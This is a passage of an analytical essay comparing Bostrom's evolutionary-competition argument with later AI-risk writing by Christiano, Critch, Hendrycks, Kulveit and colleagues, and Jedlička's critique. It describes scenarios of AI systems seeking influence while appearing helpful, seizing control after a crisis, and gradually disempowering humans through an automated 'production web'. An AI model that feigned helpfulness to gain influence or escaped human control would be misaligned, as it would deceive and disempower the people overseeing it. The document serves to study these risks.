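The argument about competing uploads also applies to AI systems, which can copy themselves as uploads can. In his longer paper, Bostrom also counts the spread of "forms of organizations" as a kind of reproductive success. A company that decides faster than its rivals could therefore win the same kind of competition, and its methods would spread as other firms copied them. Since 2019, several researchers have described futures in which the competitors are AI systems and the organisations that use them.

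### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to test the answer. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

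Machine learning, in which computers improve at a task through enormous numbers of trials, widens this gap. Christiano expects companies, police forces and legislatures to rely on it increasingly and to judge the results by measures that stand in for what people want. Profit, for example, is a rough measure of how well a company serves its customers. A company with a powerful enough system may increase its profit more by manipulating customers and regulators than by serving its customers.

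People would correct these problems for a while. Eventually society would become too complicated for them to repair through their own reasoning alone, and the repairs too would rely on trial and error with imperfect measures. Investors might still own profitable companies and try to use their wealth to improve the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

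The second half of the essay is about selection inside the AI systems. Developers search through a huge number of policies (learned ways of deciding what to do) and keep those that perform well in training. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also perform well, because performing well would get it used. Giving more influence to systems that seem helpful would not solve the problem, since seeming helpful would then be the best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. He thinks it might not produce them, because developers modify policies gradually, and a policy might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

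Organisations compete, and so do the policies inside their AI systems. Those that score well on the available measures spread, and people gradually lose the ability to steer their society. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". By the time civilisation spreads through the stars, today's human values are one fairly weak force among many, much like the shrinking share that worried Bostrom.

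Gradual decline could also end in sudden catastrophe. Once society depends on automated systems, a war or a serious cyberattack might make many of them fail together. Influence-seeking systems that had behaved well would then have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. Bostrom classifies gradual decline (a "whimper") and sudden destruction (a "bang") as different kinds of disaster, but in this scenario the decline leaves society unable to survive a shock.

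The hidden motives also make Bostrom's remedy harder to apply. A government can tax outsourcing if it can see who outsources, but influence-seeking is hard to tax if the systems doing it are the ones that try hardest to look harmless.

### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) puts less weight on the motives of any particular system. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people can take the lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

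In his main story, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find they can automate most of their own jobs, and companies that don't do so fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms with human managers. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that can run without outside input, and the human workers receive generous retirement packages.

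For a time the web supplies people with many cheap goods. The companies are therefore hard to sue, since competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The web eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

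Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up instead of losing their customers. In each version, people first lose control and later die, because competitive pressure to produce leads to the replacement of whatever is slowest. The competitors are companies and the countries that host them. Countries with loose rules attract the production web and boom, while stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance.

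This could happen even if each company's AI did what its owners wanted. Shareholders need air and food, so they would presumably tell their companies to protect the supply, but they could still give up control through a series of reasonable concessions. Suppose an automated company can negotiate a deal in an hour, but its board takes another 23 hours to approve it. If each deal depends on the one before, the company completes one a day while a rival without reviews completes 24. The board might stop reviewing most deals, even though it would prefer that every board kept reviewing them. The AI would still be following its instructions, but the owners would know less and less about what it was doing.

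If this answer is right, much depends on the size of the early handicap. The probes in Shulman's argument about colonising space lose almost nothing by carrying instructions to create happy lives later, whereas a board that insists on understanding every deal could lose most of its business within a year. Owners might avoid much of this handicap by setting general limits, such as a ban on polluting drinking water, and checking only the results. That would work if they could state the limits well and trust the measurements, but Christiano doubts they can.

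Critch recommends that developers build AI systems with strong preferences against marginalising people, and that governments and companies find ways to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He doesn't say what level would be tolerable, and thinks it would have to be worked out separately for each industry.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats AI systems more like competing species. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), Hendrycks expects evolutionary pressure to favour selfish species (those that put their own spread first), probably including future AIs, and thinks this may lead to human extinction.

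This is closer to biology and to Bostrom's fitness-maximisers than Critch's story, in which a company can contribute to the disaster without any selfish system inside it. But since developers choose which systems to copy, a selfish system spreads only if its selfishness helps it win customers or the developers don't notice it.

### Six claims about human participation

Kulveit and colleagues bring these ideas together in a general account of how people could lose their influence without any sudden leap in AI or any coordinated attempt to seize power. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what humans want, and apply the word to economies and governments as well as AI. Their argument consists of six claims:

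1. Economies, governments and other large social systems mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
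4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment spreads far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

The second claim contains the central mechanism. Coffee is available because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and customers can afford it mainly because they earn a living too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

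Culture also depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another.

They give "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a minor early example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and researchers could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems with a few lines of text. Because people posted the conversations, the example shows that an idea can survive in AI models, but not that it can spread without human help.

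States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore give less attention to their citizens. AI could give every government a similar source of income. It could also replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and predict protests early enough to stop them.

The comparison with oil states makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Many governments pay pensions to retired people, partly because retired people vote, so deliberate influence can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and human officials administer the payments. No country has yet tested how well votes protect citizens when the government needs neither their work nor their obedience.

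The fifth claim is why fixing one system might not be enough. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. The policy would solve an economic problem but make the political one more important. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to help them replace more people.

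How dangerous this feedback is depends on its strength. Suppose that whenever people lose influence in the economy or in politics, they then lose half as much in the other. An initial loss of 1 point in the economy leads to further economic losses of 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, for a total of about 1.33 points. If every loss instead causes an equal or larger one in the other system, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues recommend looking for early signs of such loops, but they don't estimate how strong the loops are.

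### How the argument compares with Bostrom's

Each of Bostrom's main premises has a counterpart in the 2025 paper:

| Question | Bostrom | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What can multiply quickly? | Uploads and AIs | AI systems, for the price of computing power |
| What do competitors give up? | Consciousness, play and other things they value for their own sake | Human involvement in work, decisions and culture |
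| Who falls behind? | Hobbyists, who keep their own mental functions and pastimes | Firms, officials and states that keep humans involved |
| How does it end? | Eudaemonic agents die out or own a shrinking share | Absolute or relative disempowerment |
| What could prevent it? | A singleton | International coordination, with taxes and regulation as stopgaps |

In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth but lose economic influence. For example, if they earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income, and their income doubles while the economy grows to 12,000 units, their share falls from 60 percent to 1 percent. This closely resembles Bostrom's case of eudaemonic agents who survive with a shrinking share. In both papers, this outcome counts as an enormous loss of potential even if nobody is worse off than before.

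In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, and companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Food could become unaffordable while other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, stayed cheap. Bostrom's other case, in which eudaemonic agents lose everything and die out, is the extreme form of absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a version in which people survive, but like farm cattle, in the care of systems they neither understand nor control.

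That example shows that people can be wealthy without having influence. Bostrom mostly measures the loss in resources, such as stars that fitness-maximisers reach first. Kulveit and colleagues also care about whether people can direct the resources they own. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. A family that lives on shares in companies it doesn't understand may be in a similar position. The patient investing that might protect eudaemonic agents is therefore less reassuring here.

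Both papers describe competitors who act on what they expect to happen. Bostrom imagines powers that cut back on music and leisure because they expect to lose to rivals who have none. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace. This disinvestment seems likely to be more common, because it doesn't require anyone to sacrifice what they value most. A student who wants a steady income has a good reason not to spend five years training as a translator. If enough students make the same choice, clients will have to use AI translation even where human translators would have been better. The forecast that AI will replace translators can therefore come true even if it was too optimistic about AI.

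The two scenarios also differ in what happens to those who resist. A hobbyist upload that can't pay for its hardware stops running. A manager who refuses to delegate decisions to AI may lose her job, but she is still alive and can still vote. Institutions could change much sooner than populations, because boards can replace managers in a week, while even uploads that copy themselves quickly need time to outnumber their rivals. But competition between institutions also leaves many people with a reason to oppose it.

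The papers differ most in what counts as a disaster. If AI systems turned out to be conscious and lived rich, playful lives while humans became powerless but comfortable, Kulveit and colleagues would call this disempowerment. Bostrom might not call it a disaster, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between minds on silicon and minds made of neurons. But he would see a catastrophe if people uploaded themselves, stayed in charge of their society and freely traded away their mental functions until none of them felt anything. That society might remain aligned under the 2025 definition for most of the process, because it would keep giving people what they asked for.

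Both standards are also hard to apply when people's wishes change. Bostrom worries that eudaemonic agents may lose interest in the things that make them eudaemonic. Kulveit and colleagues accept in a footnote that culture shapes what people want, so a culture run by AI might satisfy human preferences by changing them. They think one can still ask how different cultural patterns affect human welfare, but that requires an idea of welfare that goes beyond getting what one wants.

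The proposed remedies are similar. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, much as Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing to subsidise eudaemonic minds. They warn that because such measures sacrifice value, companies have a reason to evade them, and that if only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Christiano likewise expects states that "put on the brakes" to fall behind economically and militarily. Bostrom made the same point when he said selection would return at a higher level. None of the later authors concludes that the world needs a singleton, though an agreement strong enough to solve this problem might fit Bostrom's broad definition of one.

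Bostrom and Critch expected very different timelines. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a whimper of this kind might take a relatively long time. Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50 percent chance that people would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to their extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Kulveit and colleagues quote these figures, which are Critch's personal judgement and not the output of a model.

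### Anticipation and influence

Kulveit and colleagues certainly drew on some of the earlier work. They quote Bostrom's 2002 description of core values eroding through evolution and cite his 2014 book for the image of a Disneyland with no children. They also cite Hanson's 2016 book on uploads, whose world they describe as populated mostly by short-lived copies of a few ultra-productive people. Papers can also resemble each other because they start from the same ordinary facts about competition.

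Kulveit and colleagues don't cite Bostrom's 2004 chapter or Hanson's 1994 article. Bostrom's chapter anticipated much of their 2025 argument, but their citations don't show that it influenced them, even where the parallels are closest. Their paragraph on anticipatory disinvestment has no citations, and when they describe relative disempowerment as a loss of potential, they cite Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. They may have arrived at both ideas independently, or they may have met parts of the chapter through Bostrom's later book or in conversation, since they thank Shulman, among others, for discussions and feedback.

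The idea of an economy with nobody to benefit from it also passed indirectly, through Alexander, from a discussion of uploads into one about automated firms. In 2016 he wrote about an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch credits him with the term. Kulveit and colleagues cite his essay for a possible path to Bostrom's empty Disneyland. They also say that a scenario published by Critch and Stuart Russell in 2023, which includes the production web, matches their own.

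The evidence about Christiano is weaker. He writes that none of the concerns in *What failure looks like* are novel, and his phrase "going out with a whimper" recalls Bostrom's category, but both men could have taken the word "whimper" from Eliot's poem.

Some of the other influences have little to do with uploads. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether AI could multiply so fast that people could no longer afford necessities or defend their property. They also cite a 2024 paper on competition between states, in which MacInnes and colleagues explain how states have treated their citizens. The paper concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", which could also summarise Bostrom's argument.

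### What researchers have measured so far

The stable labour share suggests that AI had not yet displaced people from the American economy as a whole when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. But the labour share doesn't measure who makes decisions. A doctor who approves whatever a program recommends may earn the same salary as one who makes her own diagnoses. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how much widely read or watched material they create.

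Research on culture and relationships suggests how well AI can compete for human roles. Porter and Machery reported in 2024 that readers could not distinguish AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. Kleinert and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI was better than humans at making people feel close in emotional conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. The second result suggests that people's beliefs about AI can limit its advantage, and that companies would have a reason to hide that users are talking to AI.

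*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which Nozawa and colleagues placed robots in family homes to test whether the robots could comfort children separated from their mothers. The robots could not speak, but they responded to touch and gave off warmth. Children bonded with them within days and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. Jedlička adds that there is no conclusive evidence yet on whether such machines replace human relationships in the long term.

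These studies test whether AI can fill a role, not how often people hand that role over. A child can love a robot and still depend on her parents for every important decision. The studies also don't test whether competition forces anyone to delegate, and the argument depends on that too.

### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would accept disempowerment as quietly as these scenarios suggest. In a 2026 paper, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues along with a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, accumulate until society collapses. He accuses both of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and society adapts to it.

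His more specific objection is that both accounts rely on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that could slow the process. In the earlier numerical example, people who lost economic influence also lost political influence, but the loss might instead make them organise. Suppose they gained half a point of political influence for each point of economic influence they lost, and regained half a point of economic influence for each point of political influence they gained. An initial loss of 1 point of economic influence would then shrink to 0.8.

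Jedlička gives historical reasons to expect such a reaction. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The Writers Guild of America won rules on the use of AI in its 2023 contract. He thinks highly skilled workers may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also imagines a political conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it.

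People's beliefs about AI could matter as much as what AI does. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could lead people to restrict it before it becomes powerful. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological one. Anticipatory disinvestment is the opposite response, in which people who expect AI to win give up early instead of fighting it.

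Kulveit and colleagues do discuss whether people would notice the danger and coordinate resistance, and they explain why protests might fail against an automated police force. Critch comes even closer to Jedlička's picture. In one version of his story, citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments can find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would be strong and early enough.

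Jedlička's examples support both sides on this point. A writers' strike works because studios need writers, and riots frighten governments partly because soldiers may refuse to fire. According to the second claim, AI would remove these kinds of dependence. Resistance should therefore be most effective while employers and governments still need people, and less effective each year after that. Jedlička also says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

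Jedlička also argues that the United States, the European Union and China will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so there is no single path into the future. This makes any detailed forecast less likely to be right, but it doesn't necessarily make disempowerment less likely, because different paths can lead to it. Critch wrote several versions of his story to make that point. To show that disempowerment is improbable, a critic would have to identify paths that avoid it, such as one where a region restricts AI and remains strong enough to keep doing so. Jedlička doesn't identify any, and he accepts that some paths may end in the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

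He doesn't discuss Bostrom's 2002 or 2004 papers, but his charge of determinism fits the beginning of the 2004 scenario better than its conclusion. Bostrom supposes that progress continues to accelerate until uploading is possible, and that people then use it. He says nothing about religious movements that might forbid it or unions that might strike against it. However, Bostrom explicitly rejects the idea that evolution makes the outcome inevitable, and much of his paper is about how societies could change it.

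He also considers a war over resources, but it takes place among uploads and other advanced agents after the technology has spread. Jedlička is interested in a conflict that would come earlier, while ordinary people could still decide whether the technology should spread. Hanson came closer to this in 1994, when he predicted that voters would react fiercely against uploads who undercut their wages.

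The most serious omission in the 2004 paper is negative feedback. In Bostrom's scenario, powers that foresee they will lose give up their valued activities sooner, but he doesn't consider that the same foresight might help them agree on a common tax. He does say that a series of disasters could speed up the creation of a singleton. Jedlička's social singularity could supply some of the political will that Bostrom's remedy needs.

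The differences between countries that Jedlička emphasises would not reassure Bostrom, because he thinks selection acts on them. The more AI speeds up growth in less cautious regions, the less time a cautious region has to persuade them to join it.
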